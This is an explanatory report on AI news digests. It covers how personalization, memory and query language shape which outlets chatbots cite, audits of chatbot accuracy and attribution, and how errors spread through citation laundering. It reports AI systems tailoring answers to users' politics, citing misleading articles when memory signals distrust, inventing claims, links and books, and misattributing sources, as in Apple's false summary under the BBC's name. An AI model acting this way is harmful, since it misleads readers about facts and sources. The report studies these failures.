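The concentration of citations in a few outlets might matter less if each reader's digest drew on different ones. Whether personalization broadens the news depends on whether we measure the range of outlets one reader gets, how much the outlets differ between readers, or the range the public gets altogether.

Suppose ten people each read two outlets, with no overlap, so together they read 20. Then they all switch to the same digest, which draws on five outlets. Each person's number of outlets rises from two to five, but the group's total falls from 20 to five.

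| What the ten people read | Outlets per reader | Outlets any two readers share | Outlets for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outlets each, all different | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| The same digest of five outlets | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Personal digests with three common outlets and two chosen for the reader | 5 | 3 | 23 |
| Personal digests that each use one favourite outlet | 1 | 0 | 10 |

A survey would show the switch to the shared digest as an improvement, because each person would truthfully report using more outlets. Personal digests can give each reader as many outlets as the shared one while giving the group far more. They can also leave each reader with a single outlet while the group still has ten. These figures don't measure the number of independent origins, since all 23 outlets in the third row could be running the same agency dispatch.

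### What happens when the reader's profile changes

Minici and colleagues repeated their comparison of three AI models and Google News with sixteen invented readers. The instructions to each model described the reader as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing. No profile significantly changed the results for the number of outlets, the spread of links among them, or the outlets' politics and factual reliability. Pooling similar profiles, such as all the right-wing ones, made no difference either.

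But the researchers used profiles made of a few adjectives, with no account histories, and such profiles are a poor substitute for months of conversation. Answers also vary by chance. When the researchers repeated the same requests to GPT-4o-Mini, the median overlap between two sets of links was 0.8, or about nine links in common for lists of ten. A small profile effect would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

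*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) also found almost no effect. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 13 political parties in the US and Japan, using three reader profiles: a neutral person who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. Across 3,861 answers, the mix of publisher types hardly changed between profiles. However, the study put all news media in one category, so it would have missed a switch from a left-wing newspaper to a right-wing one.

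In April 2026, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that no study had directly tested how features such as memory affect the news sources people see (*Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See*). Hagar (2026) then tested memory in a controlled setting in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. He asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar changed only the stored memory of the user, which was at most two sentences long.

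| What the memory said about the user | Effect on citations |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named outlet | The outlet appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| Is a Republican | The first three citations moved right, by about one swapped source in every five answers |
| Is a Democrat | No significant change |
| Is a college professor, or a real estate broker | No significant change |
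| Distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the election's integrity | A similar move to the right, and the misleading article appeared in about six more answers per 100 |
| Keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

Naming an outlet had by far the largest effect. When the memory named a right-leaning outlet, GPT-6 Astra put it among its first three citations in 78% of answers, up from 24%. The Republican label had a much smaller effect, which was statistically clear in only two of the six models. An earlier test with different models could easily have missed an effect that small.

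Citations of misleading articles rose on average, but the change varied sharply between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 54% of answers when the memory expressed distrust of the media, up from 24% without a memory, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. The memory also included a theory about the election, so we can't tell which part mattered.

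The number of sources a model cites also limits how much two readers' sources can differ. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, and two answers that each cite seven must share at least four. The OpenAI models cited about three, so two readers could get entirely different sources. Even then, all readers' sources would come from the same ten articles.

Hagar ran the models in a research system, not a commercial product. In a commercial product, a profile can also change the search queries, which could make the effect larger. Real memories are also longer and messier than a single sentence, which could make the effect smaller.

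There is less evidence from real account histories. CJR describes a study in which MIT and Penn State researchers used 38 people's interactions to compare models' answers with and without memory. With memory, models tended to reflect a person's political outlook, including in a news update. This finding concerns the content of the answers, not which outlets they cited.

People may also not know what their chatbot has stored. Another study that CJR describes examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. A digest could therefore favour one newspaper because the chatbot stored a reader's passing remark.

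Tests with real user histories are hard to run because each answer can influence what the user asks next. Researchers can recruit users or create simulated accounts, but simulated users that follow fixed rules behave too predictably, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). The paper proposes having AI agents operate the accounts instead.

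### The language of the question

A question's language can affect which sources a system cites, even when the system knows nothing else about the reader. Carragher and Carley counted citations to outlets in particular countries, using conversations from AI Search Arena. When people asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

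Because some state outlets have huge audiences, the researchers also compared them with commercial outlets of similar size. Across 2,961 citations in 16 countries, the AI systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as the matched commercial ones. State outlets got almost exactly the share of citations expected from their web traffic, while the commercial outlets got only 61% of their expected share.

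Russia and China account for 58% of those citations and for most of the effect. The four countries with the most citations were very different:

| Country | Citations to its outlets | Share to state-controlled outlets | Those outlets' share of news traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 22% | 28.7% |
| China | 689 | 23% | 16.8% |
| Vietnam | 625 | 3% | 0.7% |
| Brazil | 258 | 0% | 0.0% |

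Vietnam's figures look too low for a one-party state that controls the press, so the labels probably miss many of its outlets. The paper's country counts put the state share at 15.3% at most, so the 16.7% figure seems to come from a slightly different set of citations.

The result doesn't establish a general rule about countries. In a test that gave ten countries equal weight, AI systems cited state media more than expected from those outlets' traffic in seven countries and less in three, a split that could easily be due to chance. The English-based data from Ahrefs showed no preference for state media.

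People in AI Search Arena also chose their own questions. Those who wrote in Russian may have asked more often about the Russian government's statements, for which state media would be an obvious source. Asking each system the same questions in several languages would separate the effect of language from that of subject.

If the effect is real, readers can get different sources without being better informed. For example, if a Russian speaker and an English speaker asked about the same event, the Russian speaker's digest would rely more on Russian state-controlled outlets.

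### Did search engines and aggregators broaden people's reading?

Most earlier studies found that people who used online intermediaries, such as search engines, social networks and news aggregators, read more outlets. Critics had warned that these services would trap users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable news. Like AI digests, the services choose what to show people, so the findings give some reason for optimism.

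Fletcher and Nielsen (2018), in *Automated Serendipity*, used surveys from the UK, the US, Germany and Spain. In all four countries, people who found news through search engines used more online sources on average, and were more likely to use both left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

Surveys depend on memory, so Scharkow, Mangold and colleagues (2020), in *How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news*, used browsing records instead. They counted visits to 319 news sites by 2,970 German internet users in November 2012 and 2,035 in December 2018. They compared each person's browsing on different days, so lasting differences between people, such as interest in politics, couldn't explain the results.

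On days when people used Google, Facebook, Twitter or web portals more than usual, they read more news from more outlets. For example, someone in 2012 who visited Twitter twice as often as usual would be expected to read about 41% more news from 28% more outlets. The increase was largest and most consistent with Google. This pattern doesn't fully prove that using these sites caused the extra reading, since a person curious about a story may search more and read more on the same day.

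Other browsing studies had similar results. *Post Post-Broadcast Democracy?*, by Stier, Mangold and colleagues, covered six countries. It found that daily use of intermediaries increased the diversity of people's news sources, according to GESIS, the German institute where some of the team worked. In the UK, heavier users of intermediaries relied less on the BBC and spread their reading more evenly, according to the Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news diets*. The underlying paper, *More Diverse, More Politically Varied*, adds that they also read more partisan outlets.

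These studies mainly measured how widely each person reads. The British result also suggests a gain for the public, since people who rely less on the biggest outlet have more attention for other outlets. But if a search engine sends everyone to the same additional sites, each person can read more outlets while the public as a whole reads fewer.

The findings don't carry over directly to AI digests, because intermediaries broadened reading by sending people to news sites. Scharkow and colleagues counted an outlet only if someone spent at least ten seconds on its site. People rarely visit the sites that a digest cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked 900 US adults for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews.

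Digests therefore add almost no outlets by the German study's standard, and they reduce the number if people stop visiting sites they used to read. A digest that combines five reports may still broaden what readers know, but we can't tell from these browsing studies whether it does.

### Different wording from the same source

Suppose two neighbours ask their chatbots about the ferry fire. One has told her chatbot that she commutes by ferry, and her digest opens with the cancelled sailings. The other works in insurance, and his opens with the ship's safety record. Both digests say that 12 people were injured, a number that comes from the same agency dispatch. When the neighbours compare notes, each may treat the other's digest as confirmation because the two look different, unlike two copies of one newspaper.

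There is good evidence that AI systems adapt their answers to the user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies and randomly assigned each simulated user a political identity. Every system accommodated the user on the harmless question of whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of the six kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. The systems could also infer a user's general ideology, so accommodation could spread to subjects the user hadn't yet raised.

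The experiment measured the positions that systems took. It does not show whether different answers relied on the same source, or whether readers would mistake tailored versions for separate reports. Experiments by Yousif and colleagues make that mistake plausible, because participants gave a repeated source too much weight. But each participant read all the articles, and none compared a personal digest with a neighbour's.

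Comparing the links would reveal the overlap if both digests cited the agency, but not if one linked to national site A and the other to site D.

### Fewer stories in common

Readers of the same newspaper see the same front page, even if they don't read all of it. With personal digests, one reader may get a story about a hospital closure while another gets football transfers. They might have fewer public events in common to discuss, even if both digests use excellent sources.

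News organisations were moving away from showing all readers the same selection of stories even without chatbots. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, found that seven of nine organisations personalized some part of their service. One had partly automated a newsletter that staff used to compile by hand, when, in an engineer's words, "everyone got the same". The interviews do not show whether readers now know fewer of the same stories.

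Tests of AI profiles can't settle this either. Minici and colleagues asked about the same 24 topics for every reader, and Hagar gave every simulated user the same five questions. Because the topics and questions were fixed, both studies could detect a change of outlets but not a digest that left out a story such as the hospital closure.

Splitting up the audience could also make errors harder to catch. Suppose one reader in 10,000 has first-hand knowledge that a story is wrong. If a million people see the story, about 100 of them could spot the mistake. If only 1,000 people see it, there is about a 10% chance that any of them could.

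Personal digests might still overlap a lot, since a major war or election would probably appear in most of them. Most people who get news from chatbots also use other sources. To measure how much the digests overlap, researchers could collect the scheduled digests that several hundred people receive on the same day and count the stories they share. They would need to compare the result with what the same people would have seen on news sites and television, where people also skip a lot.

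## How accurately digests repeat what their sources say

A digest can draw on excellent outlets and still misreport them. In the ferry story, it could turn the agency's 12 injuries into 12 deaths, credit the number to the wrong newsroom, or repeat it a day after the coastguard had revised it. Each kind of mistake requires a different check, so the error rate a study reports depends heavily on which mistakes the researchers looked for.

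### Five kinds of error

The examples in the table come from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run with the BBC, and from its companion, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters.)

| Error | Example | What a checker has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Perplexity said Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it | The law itself |
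| Claim the cited page doesn't support | ChatGPT gave precise figures on China's exports that appeared in neither of its two sources | The cited pages |
| Wrong attribution | Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies | Who reported the fact first |
| Outdated information | Copilot said in 2025 that NATO had 30 members, although it had grown to 32 by 2024 | The facts on the day of the answer |
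| Lost context | ChatGPT said climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events, but researchers had investigated only 29 of them in detail | What a reader needs to know to avoid being misled |

Fact-checking won't catch an unsupported claim that happens to be true. Comparing a digest with the page it cites won't catch outdated information if the page is outdated too, as with Copilot's NATO figure, which matched the 2023 article it cited. Lost context is the hardest problem to find because every sentence can be true and well sourced, so the checker has to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

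The RTBF error also makes independent original sources harder to count. RTBF had given the agencies a joint byline, but Perplexity wrote only "According to RTBF".

### What 271 journalists found

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters used the free versions and collected the answers in May and June 2025. In the main part of the study, 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers.

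Reviewers judged each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added opinions of its own. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. An answer with no links to specific pages counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

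By these rules, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. The most common significant problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Accuracy problems, including misquotations, were significant in 20%, and 14% lacked important context. These groups overlap because one answer can have several problems.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts, leaving out quotations | Context |
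|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini was by far the worst at sourcing but had the fewest significant factual errors, not counting errors in quotations. It also raised the overall share of answers with a significant problem by a lot. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers had a significant problem, and 18% had a significant sourcing problem.

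Part of Gemini's poor score may come from how the broadcasters phrased their questions. They began each one with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to it. One answer included the phrase "drawing from NPR sources" but listed 11 sources, none of them NPR. The EBU suggests the request may have caused this behaviour, which affected 54% of Gemini's answers and at most 4% of any other assistant's. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, so readers had no direct way to check them.

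### How far to trust the broadcasters' figures

The most obvious objection is that the broadcasters were judging how other companies' products used their own work. They compete with those products for audiences, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. Project teams rechecked every significant problem, and the organisers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, though the journalists still knew they were reading AI answers.

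Error rates ranged from 26% to 67% across sets of about 120 answers, a much wider spread than chance would produce. The assistants may work better in some languages, or some newsrooms may have applied the scale more strictly. The study can't separate these explanations.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results can be roughly compared over time. The share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to put down to chance. However, the second round used only free versions of the assistants, while the first used paid versions of some, so the figures may understate the improvement. They may also overstate it, because the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants to answer. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could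 be due to chance.

The EBU's 2025 figures are a good record of what free assistants did in mid-2025 but a poor guide to the error rate today, because the models have changed. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash, and companies have since replaced both with stronger models. In October 2025 the EBU said its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures.

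### Tracing a passage to its publisher

The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a test of attribution alone by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied a passage from each article. They gave the passages to eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries.

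The tools often guessed when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools invented links, and others cited syndicated or copied versions, the error that matters most for tracing original reports. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee a correct citation.

The researchers used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so obscure articles can't explain the tools' failures. But the test doesn't show how much better Google is, because the researchers excluded every passage on which Google failed. Few readers paste in a passage and ask where it came from, so the results are better evidence of whether a tool can identify a source than of how often a normal digest gets one wrong.

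### Whether the cited pages support the claims

The EBU study left out Google's AI Overviews because they often didn't appear for its questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested them in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a much larger, automated study. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that its overview cited.

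| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., a time one page gave for the 2025 ceremony |
| In none of the cited pages | 7.0% | A named website was selling tickets for the Coachella festival |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the pages described a fly-by |
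| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, when one page said 2023 |

The last three rows add up to 11% of claims. To test the method, two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98.

The true rate could be lower. The researchers couldn't read social media pages, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers fetched them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported.

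The test was lenient in other ways. A claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and the Oscars example passed even though its evidence came from the previous year. About half of the searches were about sport, so the overall figure isn't specific to public affairs. Overviews about politics did better than average, with 94% of claims supported, but there were only 162 of these overviews.

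Measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the unit is a claim or a whole overview. Although 89% of claims had support, only 42% of overviews had support for all of their claims, because an overview contained about 13 claims on average.

Xu and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the quality of the cited sites and the share of claims those sites supported, so citing better outlets would not by itself fix the problem of unsupported claims.

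An AI answer can become more accurate while its cited sources support it less. Oumi, an AI startup, ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times, using a standard set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, mismatches between overviews and their cited sources rose from 37% to 56% of searches, according to TechSpot. A model can produce a correct answer from its training, or find it on one page and link to another, which makes the answer harder for readers to check.

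In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson rejected the study, objecting that one AI had graded another, that the questions came from an old benchmark known to be full of errors, and that they didn't resemble real searches. The last objection doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues, who used trending searches, but they also relied on an AI grader.

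### Later audits of newer models

In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published results for 12,542 AI answers on news and current affairs. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that good sources don't ensure faithful answers.

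The AI judges that did the scoring agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. Small differences between chatbots are therefore unreliable, but scoring disagreements are unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 41%. Many of the errors were also small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. Forum AI counted any verifiable error, while the EBU classed an error as significant only if it could mislead, so comparing their figures can't show whether chatbots improved.

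In a September 2026 audit, NewsGuard examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots and found that 48% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. A chatbot could quote such a site perfectly and still omit this important context. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

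Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks to test whether their answers stayed the same. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that no model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave old policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent.

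The same Google search, repeated seconds later, may produce one accurate AI overview and one inaccurate one, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). An audit that asks each question once can estimate an average error rate, but it can't show that a system always gets a particular question right.

### Comparing digests with journalists

Journalists make these mistakes too, as PhoneArena and MacRumors did in their stories about Apple. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make the types of errors it studied, but points out that they have ways to correct them.

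None of these audits scored human-written news by the same rules, so the 45% figure doesn't show that chatbots are less accurate than newsrooms. Newspapers' published corrections would be a poor substitute, since they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and an editor admitted. A comparison would also need to account for length. If 1% of claims are wrong, a digest with 12 claims has about an 11% chance of containing an error, while an article with 40 claims has about a 33% chance.

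A fairer test would give journalists the same questions and pages as the chatbots and ask for answers of the same length. Other journalists would then score all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The number of errors a digest adds is more useful to someone deciding whether to read it or the original article. Suppose 2% of the claims in the articles are wrong, and the digest misstates 5% of the claims it repeats. About 7% of the digest's claims will then be wrong. A digest can be more accurate than the articles only if it corrects some of their mistakes, for example when a disagreement between two independent reports reveals one.

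### Faithful and still wrong

Suppose a ferry fire injured nine people, but the coastguard told a news agency that it injured 12. A digest that reports the agency's figure is wrong even though it repeated its source accurately. It would be right by accident if it miscopied the number as nine.

| The digest says | Does it match the dispatch? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 injured | Yes | No |
| 9 injured | No | Yes |
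| 15 injured | No | No |

Under Xu and colleagues' method, the first digest would pass and the other two would fail. A fact-checker who knew the true number would pass only the second. So when the reports they use are wrong, digests can become more faithful to them without becoming more accurate.

Old articles cause the same problem even when they were accurate when published. Copilot told the BBC's testers that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Models can also contradict their sources. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by foreign governments, though AI search summaries did worse.

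### Errors that several systems share

A chatbot's error rate, like an outlet's, doesn't show whether it makes the same mistakes as others. If four chatbots each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, an audit that scores answers separately gives each chatbot an error rate of 20%, even if all four make the same 20 errors and would confirm one another's mistakes.

The EBU's figures suggest that chatbots' errors overlap, because some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Two chatbots with these failure rates would each fail 28% of the time on average across the two questions. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on the same question about 8% of the time, but the difference in difficulty alone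 raises this to 11%.

Two chatbots can both fail without making the same mistake, so researchers also have to compare what the answers say. When asked who the Pope was in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died in April. In Forum AI's test, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made errors on childcare costs that exaggerated how unusual the United States was. Some overstated American costs and others understated costs abroad, but a reader who compared the three answers would have been more confident in a false impression.

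The EBU's testers asked all four assistants the same questions and saved every answer with its links. Researchers could use these records to count how often two assistants made the same false claim, and how often both had taken it from the same page.

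## How an error spreads and gains apparent confirmation

Suppose a passenger on the burning ferry posts online that the crew had probably left a fuel valve open. A local blog repeats the post without the word "probably". A national newspaper, short of time, reports that the crew left the valve open and credits "local media". The blog then updates its story to say that a national newspaper has confirmed the cause of the fire, although nobody has looked at the valve.

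The passenger's guess has gone through citation laundering, in which a weakly supported claim gains authority as more reputable sources cite it. Citation laundering is one form of error cascade, in which a mistake spreads through sources that each rely on earlier ones instead of checking. The example also involves circular reporting, because the blog now cites the newspaper for a claim the newspaper took from the blog. A chatbot that fetched both pages would have two sources for the cause, each crediting the other.

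### How a hypothesis became a fact in medicine

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected every English-language paper on the claim that was in PubMed, an index of medical research, in October 2007. He found 242 papers and 675 citations between them on this point.

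Four papers with original data became authorities for the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

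The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same well-known laboratory as the four supportive ones, so a preference for that laboratory can't alone explain the difference.

The claim spread mainly through review articles, which had no data of their own on the question. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. One review lay on 63% of the paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The growth in paths overstates how much support for the claim grew, because each paper that cites a review adds a new path for every chain that already leads out of it. Even so, the critical data had only 28 paths.

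The claim's wording also became firmer as it spread. In one early paper, researchers suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. In a later paper, researchers cited that one to support the unqualified statement that the deposits come before other damage. Some version of this idea appeared in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those citations were to papers that contained nothing about whether the deposits or the other damage came first.

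In another case, a laboratory found no sign of the protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as support. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Each of these distortions has a counterpart in news:

| In the medical papers | In news |
|---|---|
| Citing supportive data and ignoring critical data | Repeating a dramatic first report and skipping the follow-up |
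| Citing a review that has no data | Citing another outlet's retelling |
| Turning a hypothesis into a fact | Turning Apple's "possible" budget into an offer |
| Citing a paper that doesn't address the claim | Linking to a page that doesn't support the sentence |

Greenberg's results don't prove the claim false, because he studied citations rather than patients. He also examined only one claim, chosen when many people already treated it as established, so his study can't show how often this happens. He did use a simulation to test whether the neglect of critical papers mattered. In it, he added citations to the critical papers wherever a researcher had made the supportive claim and could have known of them. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities too.

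Research on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs shows a similar pattern. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, researchers who believed in the operation cited one another heavily across 51 follow-up studies, while a paper that questioned whether it works received only two citations.

The distortions can also affect which research gets funded. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health that discussed the protein. Eight of them ignored critical papers or presented unsupported statements as fact. Funded projects then produce more papers for later applicants to cite.

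### A toaster inventor who never existed

A false claim can appear confirmed when the press repeats it from Wikipedia and Wikipedia then cites the press. In February 2012 a group of British students edited Wikipedia's article on the electric toaster to say that Alan MacMasters had invented it in 1893. MacMasters was an aerospace engineering student at the University of Surrey, where a lecturer had warned his class not to use Wikipedia as a source. A year later one of the students created a separate article about the imaginary inventor, and embellished it over the following years.

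Several newspapers and organisations repeated the story, which lasted until July 2022, more than ten years after the first edit. Various people and companies actually developed the toaster between 1890 and 1920, a history that is harder to include in a list of great inventors.

The newspapers spread the error and could also have made it look confirmed. Wikipedia asks its editors to support what they write with published sources, so an editor who wondered about MacMasters could have found him in a national newspaper and cited it. A reader who checked the citation would have found that the newspaper supported the Wikipedia article.

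The toaster story lasted so long partly because little depended on it. Prominent news errors usually get corrected sooner, but they can reach far more people before then.

| Error | First appeared | Correction or withdrawal | Known spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan MacMasters invented the toaster | February 2012 | July 2022 | Several newspapers and organisations |
| A murder suspect had shot himself, in an alert under the BBC's name | December 2024 | BBC complaint the same week; Apple suspended the feature on 16 January 2025 | An unknown number of iPhones |
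| Russian missiles struck Poland | 15 November 2022 | The next afternoon | An alert sent to thousands of outlets, some of which repeated it |
| Summer reading list of invented books | 15 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | Two newspapers |

### One anonymous official and thousands of newsrooms

On 15 November 2022 an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Shortly before 2 p.m. New York time, AP sent an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, citing one unnamed "senior U.S. intelligence official". Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another, so a Russian strike could have widened the war in Ukraine.

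*How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, reports that thousands of outlets received the alert and that Reuters and others repeated it with credit to AP. Minutes later Fox News reported that a missile fired by Russia had hit Poland, citing "a senior U.S. official". The official might have been a second source, the same person AP had relied on, or someone else who had read the same early assessment. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, also blamed Russia. By evening a reader could have found two news agencies, a television network and a head of state in agreement, but could not have told how many of them had evidence of their own.

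Doubts got lost even within a single newsroom. On the CBS Evening News, the reporter stressed that the missiles could have been Russian or Ukrainian, but the network's tweet promoting his report began "RUSSIAN MISSILE STRIKE".

AP updated its story several times that day. Shortly after midnight, about ten hours after the error appeared, it warned subscribing newsrooms that a new assessment from three US officials contradicted the original report. That afternoon, about a day after the error appeared, it replaced the article with a correction. The missiles were Russian-made, but Ukraine had most likely fired them to defend itself against a Russian attack. Many outlets had avoided the mistake by not guessing who fired the missiles.

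AP had rules that should have stopped the alert. In AP's own account, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*, Bauder (2022) explains that the agency normally requires a second source for anonymous information, and a manager who knows the source's identity. The reporter, whom AP later fired, told colleagues that a vice president had vetted this source. People at AP said the vice president hadn't known that the reporter was using the source for this story. Fox News' *Pentagon says Russia bears 'ultimate responsibility' for missile that hit Poland* quotes internal messages obtained by Semafor, in which an editor asked whether they could send an alert or needed confirmation, and the reporter replied that the decision was "above my pay grade".

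If an agency with these rules can put out such an alert, its subscribers can't assume that every dispatch has had two checks. Most of them couldn't check the alert themselves, because they had no one in Przewodów and didn't know the official's name.

### Books that nobody had written

In May 2025 two American newspapers recommended summer novels that did not exist. The list included *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, who are both real authors. The freelance writer who compiled the list said that more than half of the books were invented, and admitted using AI without checking its output.

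The list was part of "Heat Index", a 56-page supplement from King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and inserts to newspapers. The writer put it together in February. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed it on Thursday 15 May and the Chicago Sun-Times on the following Sunday. By Tuesday the tech site 404 Media had reported the mistake and King Features had acknowledged it. Both papers then removed the supplement from their digital editions.

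Early reports made the spread look wider than it was. King Features first said that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). King Features later said that only two had used it, according to Bauder's *Fictional fiction* (2025).

Everyone in the chain seems to have relied on someone else to check. King Features had a strict policy against AI-generated material, but the writer hadn't disclosed that he used it. Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner reviewed the section because they assumed a newspaper publisher like Hearst would have edited it, a spokesman told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The Inquirer's newsroom wasn't involved either. Yet Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) noted that the cover carried only the Sun-Times'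 name and the supplement's title, without the usual label for licensed material.

The error lasted three months inside the business and five days in public. Anyone can look up whether a novel exists, which isn't true of the identity of AP's official. The novelist Min Jin Lee could also post that she had not written *Nightshade Market* and wasn't going to. Other errors in the same supplement would have been easier to miss, such as the journal references that 404 Media couldn't verify in an article on hammocks.

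### When AI is one of the links

A false claim can immediately appear to have a reputable source without going through most of the steps of citation laundering, as happened with Apple's notification summaries. In December 2024, within days of the feature's launch in the UK, an iPhone alert made it appear that BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Mangione had not shot himself, and the BBC had published no such report. Apple's software had written the false sentence and displayed it beside the BBC's logo.

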